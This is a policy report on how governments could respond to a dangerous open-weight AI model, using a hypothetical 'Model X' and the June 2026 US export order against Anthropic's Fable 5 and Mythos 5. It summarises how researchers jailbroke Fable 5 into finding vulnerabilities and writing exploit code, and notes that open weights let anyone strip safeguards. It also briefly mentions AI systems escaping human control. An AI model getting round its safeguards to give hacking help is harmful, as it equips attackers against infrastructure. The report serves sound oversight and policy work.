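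The study suggested making explicit plans for particular AI threats, because the government might have to halt the development or deployment of a dangerous system quickly. It discussed what officials would need to do this, such as the locations of major data centres and the ability to shut one down. It also proposed that national security staff learn about possible scenarios beforehand or have advisers who could brief them at short notice.

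Since then the government has appointed a chair, begun work on a warning system and published practices for control incidents. Judging by Kupor's promise, the threat-specific plans still seem to be missing. In between, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, treated incident response as one of three key capacities for AI preparedness, along with situational awareness and policy agility.

Using the power to shut a data centre to stop Model X would also stop everything else running there, while a company that rents out the machines could switch off only that model.

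### China has put AI in its disaster planning

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) interprets this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. Chinese law sets out four phases for every emergency: prevention, early warning, rescue and rebuilding. Officials already use these phases for natural disasters and public health emergencies, so they would not have to invent a structure for AI emergencies.

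In September 2025 TC260, China's national committee for information security standards, applied the four phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors. They are for companies that provide AI services, and recommend automated monitoring of model inputs and outputs. A company that hosts Model X could do this, but one that only uploads the weights has no inputs or outputs to monitor. A separate non-binding framework from TC260 and the national computer emergency team acknowledges that people can misuse open-source models.

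Zhang and colleagues conclude that most Chinese rules address content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They propose that developers adopt frontier safety policies, and that regulators require these policies and tests for dangerous abilities before approving generative AI services. They also suggest dedicated communication lines between developers and officials, post-incident reviews that avoid blaming individuals, and regular tabletop exercises based on real incidents and near-misses.

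Drawing a comparison with fire safety, Zhang and colleagues say that they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. That priority is reasonable for closed models and even more so for open models, where safety has to depend mostly on prevention. But it leaves officials short of advice on what to do after an incident. Most of the paper's measures for the response phase involve restricting access to the model or to hardware, and only the hardware measures would affect weights that have already been downloaded. Officials would also lack information to start from, since only three of 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues had published results from risk evaluations.

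China's reaction to OpenClaw shows what a government can do about AI software that people have already downloaded. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry published a security warning about it, and in March the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails and other important data by mistake. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

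According to Zhang and colleagues, the authorities acted quickly. Their measures worked on users whom the state could instruct and who had their own reasons to avoid losing data, but neither would be true of an attacker with the altered copy of Model X.

### Reporting deadlines in Europe and the US states

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI emphasizes reporting by companies to the authorities. Signing is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use the Code to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories describe levels of risk in advance, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest level. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives officials time to plan a response. Few other arrangements alert a government to a dangerous ability before it exists.

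The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, as do laws in California and New York. Suppose that in 2027 attackers use the altered Model X against a power company, and the developer learns of it at noon on Monday. If people's lives were in imminent danger, California's SB 53 would require a report by noon on Tuesday. The EU deadline would be Wednesday if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and Saturday if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, would require a report within 72 hours, by Thursday. This assumes that each law covers the developer and treats a stranger's misuse of a downloaded copy as a reportable incident, which could be disputed.

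On day 40, by contrast, nobody has been harmed, and the two EU deadlines apply only after damage has occurred. California's rule covers imminent danger, which could in principle include a confirmed test result, but a developer could argue that an ability nobody has used does not pose imminent danger. Governments may therefore not learn about Model X until the evaluator volunteers the information or the first attack occurs. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company to keep quiet. But the Code's commitments apply to companies, so it sets no deadline for the official who receives the report.

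### What other AI safety institutes offer

UK AISI suggests halting downloads and replacing the withdrawn model with a safer one, so that the dangerous version becomes obsolete sooner. Without a replacement, lawful users of Model X have a reason to look for a mirror. But if the dangerous ability comes from the original training data, the developer may need to train a new model, which can take months. By then, ordinary users might have moved to a competitor's model.

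The institute's researchers emphasize filtering training data, which developers can do only before release, and audits with full access to the model, which can also help afterwards. The institute has written a checklist of questions for developers about to publish weights. An equivalent for after release would be short and could begin with the name of the person to call at the institute.

Japan AISI has written an incident response framework for AI systems that treats incidents as inevitable. The institute warns that responders who can't tell how far a problem has spread may suspend much more than they need to. It adds two criteria to conventional guidance, observability (responders can see what the system is doing) and controllability (they can contain it). A hospital that runs Model X on its own servers could meet both, but the developer can't meet either for copies it doesn't run. The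 framework would therefore be more useful to organisations that use open models than to those that publish them.

Model X's developer and hub are also in different countries. The reporting rules in California, New York and the EU each send reports to an authority in the same jurisdiction, so someone would still have to pass the warning to the hub's country. A list of named contacts at each institute would help with this and cost almost nothing to keep. In September 2024, an international group of experts, including the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, called on governments to establish institutions for AI emergency preparedness, according to Zhang and colleagues.

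### How much warning could governments get?

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 opinion post, disputes the idea that governments can wait to finish a response plan. That idea assumes dangerous abilities will always appear in closed models first, so officials could watch those models and prepare before an open one caught up. The post is about AI systems that escape human control, but its argument applies equally to misuse. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, with a range of five to 22 months.

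The post argues that even a year may not be enough. AI companies might not report what they found, and researchers had not agreed on what evidence would count as serious. Some developers would keep publishing weights anyway, and a single developer could release a harmful model. Policymakers had not committed to act. The first objection is now weaker, since several companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had taken part in cyberattacks. The October practices provide an agreed definition, at least for control incidents. The other two objections remain, and a task force can't resolve them by writing a contingency plan.

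Once a closed model passed a dangerous threshold, officials could still use the delay before an open model matched it to agree on contacts with the hubs and warn defenders. The Super Intelligence Force gave itself 120 days to settle its approach. A plan written in that time would be ready about a month before the first comparable open model arrived, even at the five-month low end of Epoch AI's range. But the estimate is old, and a government that waited for the threshold before appointing anyone would use up that month.

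## What happened when the US government improvised in June 2026?

The US government had no settled procedure in June 2026 when it decided that two newly released AI models threatened national security. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off worldwide that evening. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before explicitly limited the release of an advanced model. The order took full effect because both models were closed.

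### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models before release. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing or pre-approval requirements. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models the scheme covers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Ten days into that period, they decided to act against Anthropic.

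Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only a small group of partners received Mythos 5, for defensive work. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests or answers resembling hacking). Anthropic says the government explicitly approved that release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

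Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

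A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time the next day, Friday 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone by about 10 pm.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide the next day.

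### How an "is-informed" letter works

Companies can normally tell from published rules whether they need an export licence, but the Commerce Department can also privately tell one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and they often come before a public restriction.

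These letters suit an emergency because few people have to agree to them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for ordinary licences.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two powers Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had been used before to impose a restriction like Lutnick's, which covered every foreign national in every country.

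His letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Whether export law covers weights that a developer has already published is a separate question.

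### What officials feared and what Anthropic disputed

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave the government's case in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, the public could use abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release, and it was reasonable to pause access while engineers checked.

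Anthropic disagreed about what the jailbreak could do. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It tested the claim over the next two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

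Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Her reading supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself, and they cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. They don't show what a determined attacker could have got from Fable 5 with more attempts.

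The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had lost officials' trust by adding about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the order to suspicions that a Chinese organisation had used Mythos. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed either concern.

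The table separates what people have said publicly from what reporters learned from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The department imposed controls on 12 June and withdrew them on 30 June | Anthropic and Lutnick, publicly |
| Amazon researchers bypassed a safeguard | Anthropic, publicly, though it disputes the severity |
| Jassy's call led to the order | Unnamed sources; Kessler testified that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" |
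| Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Sacks, publicly; an unnamed source close to Anthropic denies it |
| Officials gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline | Unnamed sources, mainly on Anthropic's side |
| The government approved Fable 5 before release | Anthropic; an unnamed source close to the company says only that officials didn't object |
| Suspected Chinese access to Mythos was a cause | Unnamed sources |

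### Decisions without rules

Officials had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government steps in. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what technical evaluations he had relied on and whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An unnamed official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as threats because they fell short of Mythos. That suggests a rule based on the underlying model's strength, under which even a small hole in a strong model's safeguards could justify action. The rule is defensible, but officials had not announced it before they used it.

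Anthropic later proposed its own standard, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack needs, and how easily people can find the technique. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. But those scores would not have settled the dispute in June, because the two sides disagreed about what the technique could do.

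It is also unclear how much notice Anthropic had. One source on its side told Axios that officials called at 1 pm on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico, reports instead that officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily. If both accounts are right, the talks began well before officials set a deadline. The letter arrived almost three hours after the deadline passed, so officials seem to have treated the deadline as flexible.

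Lutnick's order treated allies and adversaries alike. The UK's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order made no exception for British nationals. Allied governments were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week earlier, the White House had asserted in a memorandum that no supplier should be able to cut off AI that US national security staff depend on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on foreign technology could lose it overnight. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about restoring Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

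The letter applied "until further notice", and the House members had to ask which criteria would end the restrictions and who would decide. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. An unnamed US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed CAISSI, and the NSA rejected Anthropic's first changes. Anthropic says the centre's researchers found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since testers may consider a safeguard strong and still want one gap closed.

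Anthropic closed the gap with a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The other terms were promises to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's 30 June letter, as reported in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. None of these terms includes a measurable target that another company could aim for before releasing its own model.

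Other developers adjusted anyway. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the government "picking the customers". Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to restrict their models if they don't use the voluntary scheme.

More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and commit to a new way of assessing risk (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). Others blamed Anthropic, including Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who argued that the company had supplied the legal case for export controls by describing its models as weapons (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

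Despite the confusion, Fable 5 was offline about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and the decision was reversible. The speed of the shutdown and the ability to reverse it both depended on Anthropic running the model.

### If the weights had been public

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, nobody would have needed Amazon's jailbreak, because anyone could have stripped the safeguards from their own copy. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so Anthropic would in effect have released Mythos 5's hacking abilities to everyone.

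| Part of the June response | Could Anthropic have complied? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep foreign nationals from using the model | Only on its own service and at its own download page | Fewer new users, but none of the existing copies affected |
| Limit Mythos 5 to approved organisations | Only on its own service | Little, because other people could remove Fable 5's safeguards |
| Add a better classifier | Yes, by publishing it | Protection wherever the person running the model installs it |
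| Report malicious activity | Only for its own service and for outside reports | No view of private copies |
| Work with the government on future releases | Yes | As much as in the real case |

Removing the files quickly would still have helped. Under the invented download figures for Model X, people would have downloaded the files about 55,700 times by 12 June, and removal that evening would have prevented the other 344,300 expected downloads, or 86% of the total. But news of the order would probably have prompted people to post more copies elsewhere, and removal would have required the model hub's cooperation, even though Lutnick addressed his letter only to Anthropic.

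Cloud companies would have mattered more than the hub if the model was too large for most people to run at home. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offered Fable 5 to their customers, and all three lost it when Anthropic withdrew the model. With public weights, each could have run its own copy without Anthropic. The government would have needed a separate letter for each American host, and could only have asked foreign hosts outside its legal reach to cooperate.

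Allies would have kept the model, so Retailleau's complaint would have been much weaker. But some law-abiding foreign companies might have stopped using their copies for fear of US penalties. Attackers would not have had that worry, so the order might have stopped people from using the model to find and fix flaws while attackers kept using it to find and exploit them.

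## Who has the authority to coordinate a response?

A single letter was enough to take Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 because one company controlled every copy. Copies of Model X, a hypothetical open-weight model, are spread among its developer, the hub that hosts it, the firms that serve it online and the people who run it at home. These parties answer to different laws, often in different countries, so whoever coordinates a response has to work through several authorities, each with limited power over them.

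An authority may be able to order a party to act, for instance to delete a file, or to provide information, such as download logs or test results. Or it may only be able to convene people, who then decide for themselves what to do. Convening needs no legal power if the people involved trust the convener, and for Model X it may be the only power that reaches everyone except the attacker.

| Party | Who can order it to act | Who can require information | Who can convene it |
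|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The US Commerce Department, for models that export law covers; the European Commission, under the AI Act; China's Commerce Ministry, for exports | The European Commission; state regulators after some incidents | The Super Intelligence Force; the European Commission |
| Hub | Courts, if the file is illegal; probably nobody on day 40 | Police and courts in a criminal case | Any government or institute it trusts |
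| Inference provider | The Commerce Department, if remote use of a model counts as an export | Police and courts in a criminal case | US cybersecurity agencies |
| User | Police and courts | Police and courts, once they know who the user is | Nobody, if the user is an attacker |

The hub controls the main source of new downloads, yet few of these powers reach it before a crime takes place.

### What US export law can reach

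The June letter relied on the Export Administration Regulations. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is no longer "subject to" those regulations once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which includes posting it on a public website. If weights are technology or software in this sense, the Commerce Department probably lost authority over Model X on the day its developer uploaded it.

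A developer can require people to meet conditions before they download a model, and some licences limit how people may pass it on. Government lawyers could argue that a model released this way was never "published" and is therefore still subject to export law. This could have the perverse result of restricting developers who are careful about who gets the weights, while exempting those who upload them without conditions.

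The rule has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains controlled, and so do certain gun files that a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver. The department could try to add a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models, which a computer can also run directly. But a gun file makes one kind of object, whereas the same weights can summarise medical notes or write malware. The department would therefore need a test of what a model can do, and hubs would need the result before they could apply the exception.

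In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export control category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the category excludes publicly released weights and so does not cover most open development. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the practical case for the exclusion is that nobody can contain the global distribution of weights after publication.

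The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but it never removed the text. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* concludes that officials could resume enforcement without a new rule or notice. The text also covers weights trained abroad if the developer used facilities built around American chips. In principle, that could give Washington a claim over an unreleased successor to Model X, wherever the company is based. It is unclear whether the claim would survive publication, since the rule does not cover published weights.

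Hosted copies raise the separate question, discussed on the Harvard Law Review blog, of whether an AI provider has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply. According to an essay in Lawfare, the answer is far from clear, but a model's answers might qualify as exports even if access to the model does not. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes instructions for building cyberattack tools.

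For Model X, the argument about answers may be the stronger one, because publishing the weights doesn't publish everything the model might write. If that argument holds, an American inference provider could need a licence to give certain answers to foreign customers, and would have to work out which ones.

Khawam argues that export controls still work at the right chokepoints. For Model X, the plausible ones are unreleased versions, American hosts, and the advanced chips needed to run the largest models, but not the downloaded file.

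Even at those chokepoints, a private letter like the one in June is awkward when several companies hold the same model. Nothing about that letter appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, but only Anthropic needed to act on it. Any Model X host that had not received a letter might keep serving the model without knowing about the order.

### Pressure on Chinese developers

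The US government can also threaten a foreign company directly. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese technology companies.

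The Entity List restricts what suppliers may send to a listed company. A listing could cut Moonshot off from chips and software, but it would not by itself require an American hub to delete a model the company had already uploaded. Financial sanctions can go further by barring Americans from dealing with a company, which might lead a hub to close the company's account. Neither measure would automatically remove an altered copy that someone else had uploaded.

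Because the officials' complaint was about copying American technology, the same threat would be harder to use in a safety emergency. If they later told a Chinese developer that an evaluator had found a dangerous ability in its model, the company could see the warning as part of a commercial dispute. Uren quotes two specialists, one of them at OpenAI, who doubted that distillation explained the performance of Moonshot's latest model.

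Uren also opposes an outright ban on foreign open models. Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion with a self-hosted model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which a ban might have made unavailable. An order to remove one dangerous model would mostly avoid this problem, provided that officials could explain why they had chosen it.

### Free speech and the unpublished review

A US order to remove published weights could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts have protected some kinds of computer code, but weights are unusual because they consist of billions of numbers that few people could read for meaning. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections even so.

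That advice suits emergency planning, because officials would not have time to settle the constitutional question in the first 72 hours. For Model X, suitable protections might include a narrow written reason for the order, an early expiry date and quick access to a judge. A hub that removes the file on its own initiative would not raise the same issue, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If officials threatened the hub into removing the file, though, the uploader could argue that the government had made the decision.

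Since June the government has also had a framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. Because the administration has not published the framework, outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for a model that crosses borders, because a developer or US tester who found a danger during a review might not know whether they could give the model to a foreign institute for a second test.

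HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the review really is, given that Anthropic cooperated with the government and still received an export order days later. Developers of open-weight models may conclude that taking part offers little protection, or that staying out is more dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that they should still face requirements to reduce risk. Including them in the review would at least give officials a contact at the company and some test results before release, though not power over the hub.

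### Who can convene in Washington?

The Super Intelligence Force is the obvious body to convene the parties, but it has no statutory authority to compel them. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed in September. Stan reports that its leaders have nonetheless told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

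The companies may take that warning seriously because of who issued it. Andrew Ferguson, one of the vice chairs, runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies for deceiving consumers. Emil Michael is a senior defence official, and the Defense Department is a major customer. None of the four leaders heads the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter, so the task force would have to ask Commerce to use the government's best-tested emergency power.

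The task force may also seek more authority. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force will also consider how the government could respond better under its existing authorities, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). A duty to report attempts to bypass safeguards makes sense for a company that monitors its own service, but for open weights it would be either impossible to meet or endless, because anyone can remove the safeguards.

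Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Her criticism applies especially to hubs, because only a law could give officials a standing power to suspend a published file. But Congress might take years to pass one, while the task force can meet at short notice.

Agencies can sometimes coordinate a response by convening the companies involved. In a December 2026 case, American AI companies disclosed discoveries that affected some widely used encryption, and the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA assessed them jointly with the companies. They concluded that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies didn't need to order the companies to take part, because the companies had come forward themselves and had an interest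 in a shared assessment.

The same statement says the administration is bringing together AI developers, cloud providers and chip companies, which it calls the key components of the industry. The list omits model hubs, although the hub would be the first company to call in a response to Model X.

Some want CISA to have a more formal role. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to add AI to the list of critical sectors, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. The designation would give companies access to federal services and a regular point of contact, which would make it easier to convene them. But the proposal mainly concerns attacks on AI companies, whereas the danger in Model X comes from a file the company gave away.

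Prosecutors have the strongest powers over the user. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the Justice Department's new group will coordinate criminal and civil cases. The group will write guidance on how to prosecute unlawful conduct involving AI and evaluate companies' compliance measures. That guidance could affect hubs and hosts before any prosecution. If it treated promptly suspending a dangerous file as a sign of good compliance, companies would have a reason to act on the evaluator's warning.

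### Article 93 and the meaning of a recall

The European Commission has the broadest written powers over a model's developer. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the official text as of July 2026, the Commission may request that a provider (roughly, the company that puts the model on the market) restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model, withdraw it or recall it, where "necessary and appropriate". A developer could not safely treat such a request as optional, because an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* lists these requests among the ways to enforce the Act.

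According to Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, the Commission can also demand documents and other information and evaluate a model, and a panel of scientists can alert it to systemic risks. Its AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider then offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding. At least where developers are concerned, the Commission can therefore issue orders, require information and convene talks.

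These powers fit day 40 better than most of the incident rules, which apply only after harm occurs. The Act defines systemic risk to include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety or security that can spread at scale (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). A confirmed test result could meet that definition. Before requesting measures to reduce such a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern. The AI Office may use independent experts for the evaluation, and because the weights are open, they could start without the developer's cooperation.

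*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from most obligations, unless they pose systemic risk. The meaning of "open-source" is disputed. If it requires publishing the training data, most open-weight models fall outside the exemption. If published weights are enough, some capable models might escape scrutiny.

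For Model X, this dispute would matter less than whether the Commission had already classified the model as posing systemic risk. According to De Gregorio, classification depends on a model's capabilities or on the computing power used to train it. A modest model that became dangerous only after someone trained it on specialist material could have been below the threshold at release. The Commission would then have to decide whether to classify it during the emergency, and the developer would be entitled to contest the decision.

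Article 93 also doesn't explain what a recall of weights would involve. In a product recall, a company stops selling a faulty heater and asks customers to return it, and most are glad to because the heater endangers them. The developer of Model X could delete its own page, publish the hashes of the affected files, write to business customers and known hosts, and offer a safer replacement, but it could not check whether anyone had deleted a copy. Regulators would therefore have to judge the developer by the steps it took, and they could save time by publishing a list of those steps in advance.

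Supplying a model free of charge can count as making it available on the EU market, but only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity. Model X's developer probably meets that condition, since companies release weights to win customers. A pseudonymous hobbyist who uploads a version stripped of its safeguards may not, and the Commission would then have no provider to contact about the most dangerous file.

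Hubs are covered by a different law, the Digital Services Act, whose removal rules concern illegal content. A dangerous ability does not by itself make a file illegal, so a hub that learned of the altered copy on day 40 might have no duty to remove it. After an attack, the hub could gain that duty if a court or national authority found that the file broke a criminal law.

### China's controls on weights leaving the country

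China's powers are strongest before a developer publishes a model. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry was reportedly in talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) about limiting overseas transfers of model weights, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI.

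China's draft export controls have two tiers. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or core government affairs. Other advanced models would need a licence. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026) lists the thresholds as 10^26 computing operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards.

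Press accounts differ on how these conditions combine. Shivam presents the use of important Chinese data and the technical thresholds as separate triggers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says a model is covered only if it was trained on important data and also meets the size or ranking test, which would cover far fewer models. An eight-billion-parameter version of Model X would be 250 times too small to meet the size test. It could still meet the ranking test, but small models with one dangerous speciality rarely top general leaderboards.

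The ministry justified the proposal partly by the risk that malicious groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, which is close to the danger in Model X. But the draft would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, so it offers no way to get the file back. For new releases, officials could use a licence application to ask for test results. This may have little effect, since the government has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI.

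The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but its registration requirement took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register transfers of any of the 40 technologies in advance, and that no earlier revision of the list had created such an interim system. Registration covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing the technology to foreigners, and handing control of it to a foreign entity. Uploading weights to a foreign hub under an open licence might count as licensing, but ChinaTalk notes that what counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a physical item.

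Commentators disagree about how far Beijing will go. Uren suspects that frequent releases of highly capable open models are coming to an end. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so now. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight.

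The export list covers transfers abroad, so it does not determine who would order a Chinese hub such as ModelScope to remove a file. The most likely candidates are the regulators that approve public AI services. They already require providers to remove illegal content, and they could presumably suspend a hosted version of Model X. The Chinese government has enough influence over its companies that it might also get a file removed through an informal call, but outsiders would struggle to know whom to ask.

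### Model X in three countries

Suppose a company in China made Model X, an American hub hosts it, and an attacker in Germany uses the altered copy against a hospital on day 60. No single government has authority over the company, the hub and the attacker.

| Government | What it could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| China | Press the developer to delete its page and hold back the next version | The stranger's altered copy on the American hub |
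| United States | Ask the hub to suspend the files, seek its records in a criminal case, and restrict American hosts if export law allows | The developer, and copies already abroad |
| Germany and the EU | Request a recall from the developer, and prosecute the attacker | Other people who have the file |

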